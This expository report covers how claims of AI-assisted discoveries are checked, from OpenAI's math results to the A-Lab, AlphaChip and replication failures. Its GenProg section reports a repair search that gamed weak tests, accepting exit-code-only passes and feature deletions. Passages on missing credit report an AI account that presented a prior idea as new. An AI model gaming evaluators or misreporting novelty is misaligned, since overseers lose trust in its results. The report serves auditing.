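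J. L. Nielsen objected that the formal objects in OpenAI's proof did not match those in the conjecture. This is a question of statement correspondence, which cannot be settled by running Lean again. Suppose, for example, that the file defined two algebras as equivalent when their elements could be paired up in a way that preserves addition but need not preserve multiplication. The algebras of any two infinite countable groups would then be equivalent, and the formal theorem would have no bearing on Connes's question.

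The mathematics in the manuscript can be tested separately. Zhou (2026), who had been working on the same conjecture, describes OpenAI's construction in detail in *ICC Property (T) Groups Without W\*-Superrigidity*. Each group combines an infinite commutative group D with a second group H that acts on it. In the first version of D, adding any element to itself gives zero. In the second, some elements give zero only when four copies are added together. H has no elements of finite order except the identity, so every element of finite order in the combined group lies in D. The second combined group therefore contains elements of order four and the first does not, which proves that the groups are different.

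The algebras agree because they depend on D only through its dual, a space of points, and how H moves those points. The duals of the two versions of D can be matched point by point in a way that preserves probabilities and is compatible with how H moves the points. The matching need not preserve addition in the duals, so it can exist even though the groups are different.

Zhou correctly describes the objects as ICC groups with property (T) that are different as groups but have equivalent von Neumann algebras, so Nielsen's objection fails as a criticism of the published theorem. Sienicki and Sienicki also describe the main formal result as an infinite family of different groups with equivalent algebras, which matches the manuscript. Their description does not establish that the definitions used in the formal result are correct. If one of those definitions were wrong, the Lean file would no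 longer support the theorem, but the argument in the manuscript would be unaffected.

Zhou also found a separate counterexample. OpenAI's construction keeps H and changes D, whereas Zhou's keeps both and changes only how H acts on D. He had a preliminary manuscript by 27 July, five days before OpenAI's announcement, and writes that OpenAI's chapter acknowledges the two projects as independent. But GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did much of the work of finding his construction, together with the coding agent Codex and a multi-agent research system called Danus. Zhou then revised and checked the material himself, and used Lean to check selected parts. *Lean Pool* (2026), an archive of formalized mathematics, lists a formalization of his counterexample as conditional, meaning that it assumes some results without proving them.

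A document from Anthropic, *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, gives another explicit pair. Both of its groups are built from lists of four whole numbers and a group of 4 × 4 matrices called Sp₄(Z), joined in two different ways. To prove that the two ways are really different, the document has to rule out a list v of four zeros and ones for which

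u₁u₃ + u₂u₄ = 1 + v₁u₁ + v₂u₂ + v₃u₃ + v₄u₄

holds for every list u of four zeros and ones other than 0000, when 1 + 1 counts as 0. There are 15 such lists. The left side is zero for nine of them. The right side is zero for eight of them, or for none if v is 0000. The two sides can never agree on all 15, so v does not exist. A reader can check this step by hand in a few minutes, though the full proof also relies on much deeper published theorems.

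Connes's conjecture is false even if OpenAI's chapter contains a mistake, because one valid pair of groups is enough to refute it. OpenAI's stronger claim still depends on its own proof. According to Weisstein's entry *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture* in the online encyclopedia MathWorld, Sorin Popa proved that at most countably many groups can share an algebra, and later asked whether the number is always finite for groups of Connes's type. OpenAI's infinite family gives a negative answer, but Zhou's pair and Anthropic's pair cannot settle the question.

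The phrase "disproof of Connes's conjecture" can also overstate what any of these papers proves. Zhou explains that specialists had come to regard the original conjecture as too broad and formulated a narrower one for higher-rank lattices, the highly symmetric groups that inspired the original. None of the counterexamples belongs to that class.

### An error that was only in the extracted text

The assessment of Chapter 6 gave a more specific warning. The chapter is about games in which a referee asks each of two players one question, and the players answer without communicating, though they may share entangled quantum particles. If their best chance of winning one game is 90%, their chance of winning 100 games played separately is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. If the referee asks all the questions at once, the players can coordinate their answers across games and may do better. OpenAI's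 theorem states that their chance of winning every repetition still falls exponentially with the number of repetitions, for any finite game of this kind that they cannot win with certainty.

Sienicki and Sienicki's early audit claimed that one lemma in the proof had a condition the wrong way round. The manuscript's condition is

(1 ÷ (n − |D|)) × Σ P(W̄ᵢ | W_D) > δ

where n is the number of games, D is a set of games already considered, and |D| is its size. The sum runs over the games outside D. W_D means that the players win every game in D, Wᵢ means that they win game i, and the bar over the W turns this into losing game i. In words, if the players have won all the games in D, their average chance of losing one of the others is above δ.

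The proof needs such a condition to make progress. If the average is above δ, the players lose some remaining game with probability above δ. Adding that game to D multiplies the chance of winning all of D by less than 1 − δ. With δ = 0.1, doing this 50 times brings the chance below 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

The auditors had worked from text extracted from the PDF by software that dropped the bar. The resulting formula required a high average chance of winning the remaining games. Players who win every game satisfy that condition, yet adding games to D never lowers their chance. The auditors' criticism of this formula was reasonable, but the formula was not in the manuscript. When they looked at the typeset page, they found the bar and withdrew the objection. They published the revised audit on 25 August and kept an account of the mistake.

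Before announcing an error, an auditor should compare the formula with the typeset page, especially when the case depends on a sign, a bar or an index. If there is a Lean file, the auditor can also check whether the kernel has accepted the formal version of the disputed lemma. If it has, either the auditor has misread the manuscript or the formal lemma differs from the printed one.

Yuen (2026), a specialist, had a very different first reaction to the same chapter. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he recalls proving in 2016 that the players' chance of winning falls at a slower, polynomial rate. A month before OpenAI's announcement, he tried GPT 5.5 on the exponential version without much progress. He presumed that the new proof was correct, partly because of the Lean formalization, but said he had not yet digested it. He complained that the manuscript explains routine preparations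 at length and then introduces the crucial step deep in the paper as if it were obvious. He wrote that this would make him suspect human authors of hiding something.

### What later papers add

Chapter 3 has the best support from specialists. A group is sofic if permutations of finite sets can approximate any finite part of its multiplication table, with an arbitrarily small share of errors, while keeping different elements distinguishable. Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is sofic, and OpenAI constructed one that is not.

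The proof is by contradiction, starting from the assumption that permutations can approximate the group. The group contains two subgroups, Γ and J, and every element of Γ commutes with every element of J. Because of property (T), the permutations that approximate Γ divide their finite set into tightly connected pieces. The rest of the group forces these pieces to line up, so the permutations for J almost preserve them too. One piece then gives an approximation of Γ and J together, which implies that finite groups can reproduce every finite part of J's multiplication table exactly. But this is impossible because J is a copy of Thompson's group V.

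In *A conditional construction of a nonhyperlinear group and the centralizer problem*, Thom (2026) accepts the result as the first example of a non-sofic group. He writes that he and Gábor Kun isolated the mechanism behind Proposition 2.3, the general criterion at the centre of OpenAI's proof. Sienicki and Sienicki report that Kun and Thom used this criterion to find more non-sofic groups, and that Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge used it to construct one with no non-identity elements of finite order.

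How much such reuse proves depends on what the later researchers did. A paper that only cites OpenAI's criterion would fail if the criterion were wrong. Kun and Thom had to work through OpenAI's argument to isolate its mechanism, and few people were better placed to find a mistake. HUN-REN (2026), the Hungarian research network that employs Kun, reports that OpenAI's proof relies on two of his central results, so he knew exactly what those results allow.

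A later paper by Song supports Chapter 7 with a stronger theorem. The chapter concerns the closest vector problem, which is to find the point of a regular grid, called a lattice, that is nearest to a given target. OpenAI proved that it is hard even to find a point whose distance from the target is within a factor of n^(1/400) of the shortest, where n is the number of dimensions. This factor grows so slowly that it is only about 1.035 for a million dimensions, so the theorem concerns methods that are at most 3.5% off. Song's paper raises the factor to n^(1/8 − ε), where ε can be any small positive number. For a million dimensions and ε close to zero, that is about 5.6.

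Song's theorem implies OpenAI's for all large n. A method that always gets within 3.5% also gets within a factor of 5.6, so if the easier task is hard, the more demanding one is too. Sienicki and Sienicki consider this the strongest direct confirmation any of the ten results received from a later paper, provided that both papers define the problem the same way and rely on the same assumptions about which computations are hard. If those conditions hold and Song's proof is correct, it confirms OpenAI's conclusion even if OpenAI's proof has a gap.

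The later work on Chapter 8 gives much less support. Ehrhart's conjecture concerns convex shapes whose centre of mass is the only point in their interior with whole-number coordinates. OpenAI proved that the volume of such a shape in n dimensions is at most (n + 1)ⁿ ÷ n!. In the plane, this limit is 3² ÷ 2 = 4.5, and the triangle with corners (−1, −1), (2, −1) and (−1, 2) has exactly that area. A paper by Liu determines which shapes reach the limit, but it does not check OpenAI's argument that no shape exceeds it. Liu disclosed that generative AI, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had produced the paper's main result.

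Chapter 8 needs such a check more than most. Neither of its two reviewers found an error, but one found several analytic steps too compressed to verify and asked for major revisions. The other asked only for minor revisions. The Lean file is particularly useful here because Ehrhart's conjecture involves only volume, convexity, a centre of mass and whole-number points. A mathematician can therefore compare the formal statement with the printed one much more easily than in the Connes case, even if the manuscript's proof remains hard to follow.

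The outside evidence for the sphere-packing theorem in Chapter 1 is a partial recalculation. The theorem implies that equal balls in d dimensions can fill at most about 2^(−0.6044d) of space. The previous constant in the exponent, from 1978, was 0.5991. In 1,000 dimensions, the new limit is about 40 times lower, ignoring factors that matter less as d grows. One reviewer independently recalculated the constant as ½ log₂(2π/e), or 0.6044, but did not rederive all the estimates behind the theorem. The value also agrees with an earlier conjecture by human researchers.

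### Complaints about missing credit

Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, was "deeply impressed" by the sphere-packing result but recognized one of its ideas. On 3 August he published *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, which is mainly about the model's written account of its discoveries. That account presents the use of the Mellin transform, a relative of the Fourier transform, as the first new idea in the work. Miller pointed out that the same step appears in Section 5 of a 2016 paper that he had written with one coauthor and that OpenAI had not cited. The opening pages of OpenAI's manuscript do not mention the paper either, though they introduce the transform and build the first half of the proof on it.

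This is either rediscovery or unacknowledged borrowing, and neither affects whether the theorem is true. Miller assumed that the 2016 paper was in the model's training data. That is plausible, but it wouldn't prove that the model took the idea from the paper. The earlier work was easy to find, since it was the first result when Miller searched Google for "Cohn Elkies Mellin Transform".

The non-sofic group led to a similar complaint. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, the key step combined ideas from a 2016 paper and a 2019 paper that Thom co-authored. OpenAI's post had originally said that the ten problems had seen "no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Fournier-Facio objected that the two papers showed people had not been stuck. OpenAI could reply that neither paper had produced a non-sofic group,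 which was the main result. But readers of the original post would hardly have guessed how much of the approach already existed.

The critics disagreed about motives. Miller told Scientific American that OpenAI was overriding other people's work "in a deliberate way" and that this pointed to research misconduct. Fournier-Facio thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to give credit in the manuscript, and he blamed the company's publicity. In his essay, Miller had also considered an innocent explanation, that a language model may have absorbed the literature so thoroughly that it can no longer identify an idea's source. The published evidence shows that a citation was missing, but it does not show why.

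Chapter 5 has a milder version of the problem. Its reviewers accepted the proofs about the permanent but noted that the general techniques were already well known. They thought OpenAI could more safely claim novelty for the constructions that make those techniques work in this case.

OpenAI told Scientific American that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results, was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians, and planned small updates to the paper that week. It also changed the sentence about a decade without progress. Miller added a note to his essay on 16 August saying he had still received no reply. In September OpenAI faced another dispute over credit, about the Navier–Stokes equations. Scientific American (2026) reported that OpenAI denied having used two mathematicians' prompt or proofs.

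## What retractions and replication failures in data-driven science showed

Specialists could judge most of OpenAI's ten results by reading a proof. In psychology, medicine or materials science, a claim often rests on a statistical test or an accuracy score, and specialists can't check it just by reading the paper. Researchers in these fields found false results with good scores long before AI discovery systems existed.

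### P-hacking and selective reporting

Psychologists usually judge a result by its p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there is no real effect. By convention, a p-value of 0.05 or less counts as statistically significant, and journals prefer significant results. A single, honestly run test of a treatment that does nothing therefore has a 5% chance of looking like a success.

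P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives a p-value below the threshold. Suppose a researcher tests whether a drink improves memory and finds no effect, then looks only at women, then only at people under 30, then at a different memory test. If the drink does nothing, the chance that at least one of 20 independent tests is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%. In AI discovery, the analyses correspond to the candidates and the p-value to the score.

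Selective reporting has the same effect even if every analysis is honest. If 20 teams each test the drink once and only those with significant results publish, readers see only the successes.

### The psychology replications

In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from articles published in three leading journals in 2008. Each team chose from a small pool of articles, so that nobody could pick easy targets from the whole literature, and by default repeated the last experiment in the article it chose. Before collecting data, the team settled on one key result, asked the original authors to comment on the plan and registered it publicly. On average, the replications had a 92% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one first reported.

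Of the original studies, 97 had reported significant results. If all of those effects had been real and as large as reported, about 89 replications should have succeeded, but only 35 (36%) did. The average effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.403 in the original studies and 0.197 in the replications. In cognitive psychology, 21 of 42 replications succeeded, compared with 14 of 55 in social psychology.

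These figures are consistent with p-hacking and selective reporting, but they do not prove that any particular team did either. A replication can miss a real effect by chance, or because it differs from the original study in a way that affects the result.

A larger project has since found a similar pattern outside psychology. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) covers 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018, in fields including economics, education and political science. About 49% of the papers replicated, and the median effect fell from 0.25 to 0.10. The project selected only positive results, so some of the decline is the winner's curse, which affects honest studies too.

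### Where the comparison with machine search fails

A researcher might try dozens of analyses, while an AI discovery system can try thousands of candidates. Even a modest search can measurably raise scores. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) tested prediction models on 2,047 datasets and measured their AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect model). Choosing among several model configurations by their test scores raised the AUC by 0.040. Choosing the best random seed raised it by 0.045, a gain that is luck because a seed only sets the random choices in a run.

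A machine search can record every candidate, whereas a psychologist may not remember every unsuccessful comparison, and readers cannot count them. If the number of tests is known, a simple correction is to divide the significance threshold by it. A threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.0025 for 20 tests and 0.00001 for 5,000 candidates, which keeps the chance of even one false success at or below 5%. The count has to include abandoned and restarted runs, which will not appear in the log of the final run.

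Like a held-out test, this correction guards against luck but not against a bug in the evaluator.

### Data leakage

Data leakage occurs when a prediction model benefits from information it would not have in real use, or from accidental patterns in how researchers assembled the data. Its test score then overstates how well it works.

Suppose a dataset contains 20 brain images from each of ten people, five of whom have a disease. Researchers randomly assign 160 images to the training set and 40 to the test set. Almost everyone in the test set will also have images in the training set. A model that has only learned to recognise each person's skull can therefore label all 40 test images correctly, but on images of an eleventh person it would do no better than chance. Putting all of a person's images in the same set prevents this.

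The effect can be large. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, a review of 44 studies, describes an experiment in which Yagis and colleagues split one dataset both ways. Accuracy was 94% when they split it by image slice and 66% when they split it by patient.

Leakage can also occur when an input nearly reveals the answer, as in one model for predicting high blood pressure that used the patient's blood-pressure drugs. It can also occur in a model that predicts future events, if the training data come from a later date than the test data.

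The test set is part of the evaluator, so leakage is a flaw in the evaluator even when the scoring code is correct.

### How common leakage is

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, gathered 22 reviews from 17 scientific fields, which together had found 294 papers affected by leakage. They regard this as a minimum because most reviewers had read only the papers, not the code. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024, and *Which Leakage Types Matter?* still cited that total in April 2026. One review of legal research found problems in 156 of 171 papers. The list includes only reviews that found errors, so it can't show how common such errors are in science as a whole.

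Leakage has affected prominent papers too. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a 2020 cancer paper in Nature that gathered more than 600 citations before anyone found the leakage in 2023.

More recent reviews give different estimates of how common the problem is. *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* examined 119 evaluations from 95 papers on diagnosing schizophrenia from recordings of brain activity. Of these evaluations, 74 had leakage, 25 had none and 20 were too poorly described to judge. The median best reported accuracy was 97% with leakage and 86% without, though the two groups of studies may differ in other ways. In the Alzheimer's review, only two of the 44 studies met all three criteria for credible results.

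*Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* rated 85 of 91 studies as having a low risk of leakage. Its reviewers relied on the papers' descriptions of their methods and did not check the code or data. This approach can miss a lot of leakage, as a re-analysis of civil war research had already found.

### The civil war predictions

Political scientists had long used logistic regression, a simple statistical method, to study how factors such as poverty and national income relate to civil war. Several later papers reported that complex machine-learning models predicted wars far better. Kapoor and Narayanan found 12 papers on predicting civil war that used a separate test set and shared their complete code and data. Four of these claimed that complex models beat logistic regression, and those four were the only ones with leakage.

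In one paper, the researchers filled in missing values using the training and test data together, so the training data carried information about the test cases. Two others wrongly reused that filled-in dataset. The fourth used inputs that were stand-ins for the outcome. All four appeared in leading journals, and according to Princeton University's page, nobody could have caught the errors by reading the papers.

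After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, their advantage in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01.

The leakage had also helped logistic regression, but it helped the complex models more because they fit accidental patterns more easily. Giving two methods the same flawed test therefore does not make the comparison fair. Comparing an AI-written algorithm with an older one is unfair in the same way if a search has tuned only the new one to the evaluator.

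Another of the 12 papers had a weakness other than leakage. Its test data included only 11 outbreaks of war. The paper reported an AUC of 0.85, but with so few cases the plausible range ran from 0.66 to 0.95, and the model was not significantly better than the alternatives.

### The A-Lab's claim of 41 new materials

In November 2023, a team led by Yan Zeng and Gerbrand Ceder at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory announced that an autonomous laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempted. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. Software proposes a recipe for a compound that calculations predict to be stable. Robots then mix the powders, heat them and measure the product with X-rays.

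A crystal reflects X-rays strongly only at certain angles, and the pattern of peaks depends on how its atoms are arranged. A neural network uses this pattern to identify the compounds in the powder and estimate the share of each. A second program then performs Rietveld refinement, adjusting a model of the crystals until its calculated pattern matches the measured one. If the target makes up no more than half of the product, the A-Lab tries another recipe. The automatic analysis of the X-ray pattern is therefore the evaluator.

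The team had no measured patterns for its targets, so it simulated them from calculated structures. In these structures, each element has its own fixed positions. In many real crystals, similar elements such as magnesium and nickel share positions at random, which chemists call compositional disorder.

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, criticised the analysis on X soon after publication, and Leslie Schoop of Princeton joined him for a fuller study. That study, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials. Of the 36 syntheses it counted as claimed successes, 24 showed no evidence of the predicted ordering, and a disordered version of the compound was already known. In 18, the calculated pattern fitted the measurements very badly, often missing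 strong peaks. Three compounds were correctly identified but already known. Many of the syntheses had more than one of these problems.

Sometimes the measurements contradicted the prediction. In 1995, chemists had reported a compound of magnesium, manganese, nickel and oxygen in which magnesium and nickel shared positions. The A-Lab's target had the same composition, but with magnesium and nickel each occupying its own positions. That ordering should raise one X-ray diffraction peak from 33% to 59% of the height of the tallest peak. The measured peak was much lower than the A-Lab's model required.

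In other cases, X-rays could hardly have settled the question. The ordered and disordered versions of one target, which contained lead, antimony and tin, have almost identical X-ray patterns, so even a perfect refinement could not have shown that the A-Lab had made the new one. It was one of five targets related to the pigment Naples yellow.

The evaluator thus accepted poor fits, and it could not score novelty. The team had screened for novelty earlier by choosing compounds that the Materials Project database listed as theoretical, then removing compositions that appeared in two other sources. But Leeman and colleagues point out that the Materials Project contains no disordered compounds. A known disordered material could therefore be mistaken for a new ordered one.

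The A-Lab's mistakes were mostly honest errors, not exploits found by a long search. The lab tried only 353 recipes, and most of its successes came from recipes based on existing literature, before its software began to learn from failures.

### The reply and the correction

Chemistry World (2024) reports that Ceder answered the first criticisms in December 2023 with additional data and argued that it confirmed the A-Lab had made the compounds. He accepted that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

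Nature later published a correction. In the *Author Correction* by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, the team writes that it had meant the materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". It removed one compound that had been in the training data, which left 40 successes out of 57. The researchers then re-analysed the X-ray patterns by hand, and outside reviewers assessed this work. They confirmed 36 successes and found the other four inconclusive. (These are not the same 36 that the critics examined, who had included two compounds made with human help and left out seven that made up less than half of their product.)

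The correction settles the dispute over novelty in the critics' favour, but not the one over what the powders contained. Szymanski and colleagues report that they could fit each of the 36 patterns satisfactorily only by including the target, and they count partly disordered versions as successes. The critics had reconstructed the measurements from published graphs and did not present their own fits as definitive. The A-Lab therefore plausibly made most of its target compositions, which is useful but much less than discovering dozens of materials. The claim that it discovered 41 novel compounds still appears in the article's one-sentence summary on PubMed Central.

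The same confusion recurred with MatterGen, Microsoft's AI system for proposing materials. Its demonstration compound, made of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, was disordered when synthesized. Juelsholt showed in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* that the compound was already known and in MatterGen's training data.

### The paper that MIT disavowed

In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, released a paper about an AI tool at a company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder, Toner-Rodgers claimed that teams using the tool produced 44% more new materials, 39% more patents and 17% more product innovations.

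In *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), MIT stated that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper's withdrawal. Two MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, had raised concerns. MIT cited privacy law for keeping the outcome of its review confidential and did not say publicly what was wrong with the data. The problem was where the data came from rather than a search that exploited an evaluator, and repeating the statistical analysis on the same data could not have fixed it.

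### What auditors can take from these cases

The psychology replications are a good model for planning an audit. Auditors can write down the exact claim, the test and the standard for success before they run anything, and ask the original researchers to comment. The choice of standard can greatly affect the result. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, replication rates ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across thirteen definitions of success.

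Auditors should be careful about treating every mismatch as an error. When researchers on that project had to write their own code to re-analyse a study's data, they got exactly the same results less than half the time, according to The New York Times (2026). A small difference may come from a choice the original paper didn't describe.

Kapoor and Narayanan propose a 21-question form for leakage. Researchers have to explain how they kept the test data separate, why each input is legitimate, and why the test cases represent the population the claim is about. When Kapoor and Narayanan tried the form on the four civil war papers, it exposed every leak. But researchers can fill it in wrongly, so an auditor still needs the code and data to check the answers.

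The A-Lab case shows why auditors should look for rival explanations. Leeman and colleagues advise chemists to test whether known compounds, leftover ingredients or contaminants could produce the same pattern before they claim a new material. An auditor of an algorithm can likewise check whether a known method or a slow baseline explains the gain. Someone who knows which kinds of earlier work the databases leave out should separately check whether the result is new.

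An auditor of a study like the one MIT disavowed has to check the data before the statistics, by asking the company whether it supplied the data and comparing a sample with the company's original records.

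## Independent reimplementation

In an independent reimplementation, the auditor builds a new evaluator, or a new version of the method, from the written claim without using the original code. Rerunning the claimant's code would repeat any mistakes in it. Reimplementation takes more work than a rerun, and when the two versions disagree, the mistake may be the auditor's.

### The procedure

The auditor writes an evaluator from the paper or announcement before opening the claimant's code, to avoid copying its mistakes. In the 50-point network problem, an auditor who has read only the claim would probably count each linked pair of points once, while one who has seen an evaluator that counts duplicate links may count them too.

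While writing the evaluator, the auditor notes every choice that the text leaves open. For example, a paper may call a kernel "twice as fast" without giving the array sizes or the baseline. The claimant can fill such gaps, preferably in words instead of code. If nobody can fill them, the claim is too vague to check. The auditor should also test the new evaluator on an older result with a known score, because the evaluator can have bugs of its own.

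Next, the auditor scores the published result, records the score, and only then reads the original code to trace any difference to its cause. The X users who re-timed Sakana's kernels did a quick version of this.

Finally, the auditor rebuilds the method and runs it. Many constructions don't need this step, because a valid packing, for example, is valid however it was found. But a claim that a system designs better chips than engineers do also covers future runs, so a single good layout can't confirm it.

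| Step | What it can reveal | What it can miss | What the claimant must release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the evaluator | Gaps and ambiguities in the claim | Any fault in the result itself | The exact claim, with test conditions, tolerances and baselines |
| Score the published result | Exploits of the original scoring code, wrong figures, some fabrication | Overfitting to the same test cases, a misreading that both evaluators share | The winning program or object, the test inputs, software versions and hardware details, then the original evaluator |
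| Rebuild and rerun the method | Dependence on luck, unusual settings or undisclosed steps | Whether a failure is due to the claim or to the rebuild | A full description, training data, settings, random seeds and computing budget |

### GenProg's 55 repairs

GenProg, an early system for repairing software automatically, worked much like today's discovery systems. It took a buggy program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program failed. It made random changes and favoured versions that passed more tests. Once a version passed them all, GenProg output it as a repair, called a patch. A 2012 paper reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects. Papers on two related systems, RSRepair and AE, reported similar success.

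In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) applied the published patches, ran the repaired programs on the original test inputs and compared the outputs with the correct ones. They called a patch plausible if every output was correct, then examined each plausible patch to see whether it fixed the defect.

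| System | Defects attempted | Reported repaired | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |

GenProg lost 37 of its 55 successes because the patched programs gave wrong outputs on the test inputs. The evaluator had not checked these outputs. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program exited with code 0, which normally signals success. GenProg accepted 155 libtiff patches this way, and 137 of them were not plausible.

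In the PHP tests, GenProg was repairing the PHP interpreter, and the PHP developers had written their test script in PHP. GenProg's evaluator ran that script on the patched interpreter, so a bad patch could break the script that should have rejected it. If the script crashed, the evaluator still accepted the patch, because it discarded the part of the status code that records a crash. Only 29 of the 196 PHP patches were plausible.

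Another 16 of GenProg's successes passed every test but did not fix the defect, mostly because of overfitting. A typical test suite had only one test that used the faulty feature, so deleting the feature was enough to pass. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to a single deletion. Some patches left programs unable to do ordinary jobs such as decompressing files. One removed a safety check in libtiff, which reopened a security hole that let attackers run their own code.

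To show how little the search had contributed, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct ones for three, at least as many of each as any of the other systems.

They also reran GenProg after correcting the test scripts and adding tests that exposed the bad patches. GenProg produced 13 new patches for two defects, all of them wrong. After two more tests ruled those out, it produced none. Fixing the evaluator therefore removed the false successes but did not lead GenProg to correct repairs. A likely reason, given in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016), is that the correct patches two newer systems found for these defects were outside the range of changes GenProg could make.

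Qi and colleagues kept most of GenProg's evaluator and repaired its faulty parts rather than rebuilding it from scratch. Their findings were still conclusive, because for each incorrect patch they analysed they supplied a test that the patch fails, which anyone can run without trusting them. They also judged the patches that GenProg's developers had published, so no one could object that they had run GenProg badly.

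Researchers changed how they count successes as a result. According to *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020), they had mostly counted patches that passed the tests, and later put much of their effort into generating extra tests to catch incorrect ones.

All of this work depended on the published patches and test code. Qi and colleagues wanted to examine a fourth system, PAR, but could not get its patches despite repeated requests.

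Rebuilding GenProg from its papers would have given weaker evidence, because if the new version repaired fewer bugs, GenProg's developers could have blamed the rebuild. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015) describes such a rebuild, needed because the original does not work on Java programs. The researchers warn that their version may not behave exactly like the original, and they published its code so that others could look for differences.

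### The dispute over Google's chip layouts

That objection has dominated the argument over AlphaChip, Google's system for arranging the large blocks on a chip. These blocks, called macros, are mostly memory, and their positions affect the chip's speed and power use. AlphaChip places them one at a time. A program then calculates a "proxy cost" from estimates of wire length, density and congestion, and AlphaChip learns to make layouts that lower this number. A layout's true quality is known only after other software has placed the millions of remaining parts and routed the wires.

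In a 2021 Nature paper, Google reported that its system took under six hours to produce chip layouts as good as or better than those of human engineers. It also reported that the system beat simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes to a layout and gradually stops accepting those that make it worse.

Most of the layouts were for Google's confidential processors, so outsiders could not rescore them and had to rebuild the method. Google published code in 2022, but supplied two important parts, including the proxy cost calculation, only as compiled programs without source code. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), at the University of California, San Diego, worked out what those parts did, tested the system on other chip designs, and found that simulated annealing and human experts outperformed it. In *The False Dawn*, Markov (2023) combined their results with those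 of a second critical study, done inside Google, and argued that errors in the Nature paper substantially undermined its integrity.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied for Google that the San Diego team had not run the published method. Their main complaint was about pre-training, which the team had skipped. AlphaChip is meant to train on other chip blocks before it is used on a new one, and for the Nature paper it had trained on 20. On Ariane, a public processor design, AlphaChip took 48 hours without pre-training to approach the results it could reach in six hours with pre-training.

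The reply listed other differences. The San Diego team had used 26 processes to gather training experience instead of 512, and eight GPUs instead of 16. They had stopped training before it converged on the four designs for which they had published full training curves. Their designs used 45- and 12-nanometre manufacturing technology, while Google's used technology below 7 nanometres.

In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng and colleagues repeated the work with most of these points in mind. They started from a pre-trained model that Google released in August 2024, raised the number of processes to 256, doubled the training and added 7-nanometre designs. They kept eight GPUs, citing a paper in which Google researchers recommend this setup. They also calculated the final proxy costs with Google's compiled program, so an error in their reconstruction of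 it could not distort those scores.

With AlphaChip, they got a proxy cost of 0.761 on Google's public 7-nanometre version of Ariane. This is better than the 0.787 in Google's own code repository, which is good evidence that they ran AlphaChip properly. But simulated annealing reached 0.750, with an estimated wire length 14% shorter.

The other results are more mixed than the paper's conclusion suggests. Annealing had a lower proxy cost than pre-trained AlphaChip in six of nine combinations of design and technology, and shorter routed wires in seven. By the team's count, AlphaChip did better on total timing violations in six, but the figures in their table support at most five. On the larger designs, human layouts were better overall in five of six cases. AlphaChip also used far more computation than annealing, with the equivalent of 21,507 processor-hours for one design compared with 896.

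Google's complaint about pre-training was partly right. Pre-training saved little time on the standard Ariane designs. But on a version four times as large, AlphaChip learned nothing useful from scratch and succeeded with Google's pre-trained model. Annealing still did slightly better on this larger design.

Goldie and colleagues write that a second team at Google reproduced the results and then rebuilt the method, and that AlphaChip layouts went into three generations of Google's processors. In a blind comparison on 20 blocks, Google's engineers preferred AlphaChip to one commercial program by 13 to 4 and to another by 15 to 1, with ties on the rest. Nature investigated the criticisms and published an addendum in September 2024, which Goldie and colleagues regard as a vindication. Deployment is evidence that the layouts are good, since Google has little reason to put inferior ones in its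 own chips. But outsiders can't examine those layouts or the alternatives engineers rejected. Communications of the ACM reported that it asked Google for benchmark results showing AlphaChip's performance and did not get them.

Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Kahng helped develop RePlAce, one of the older methods that Google reported beating in its paper. Goldie and colleagues say that Markov coauthored the critical internal Google study and later presented it as a separate evaluation without disclosing his role.

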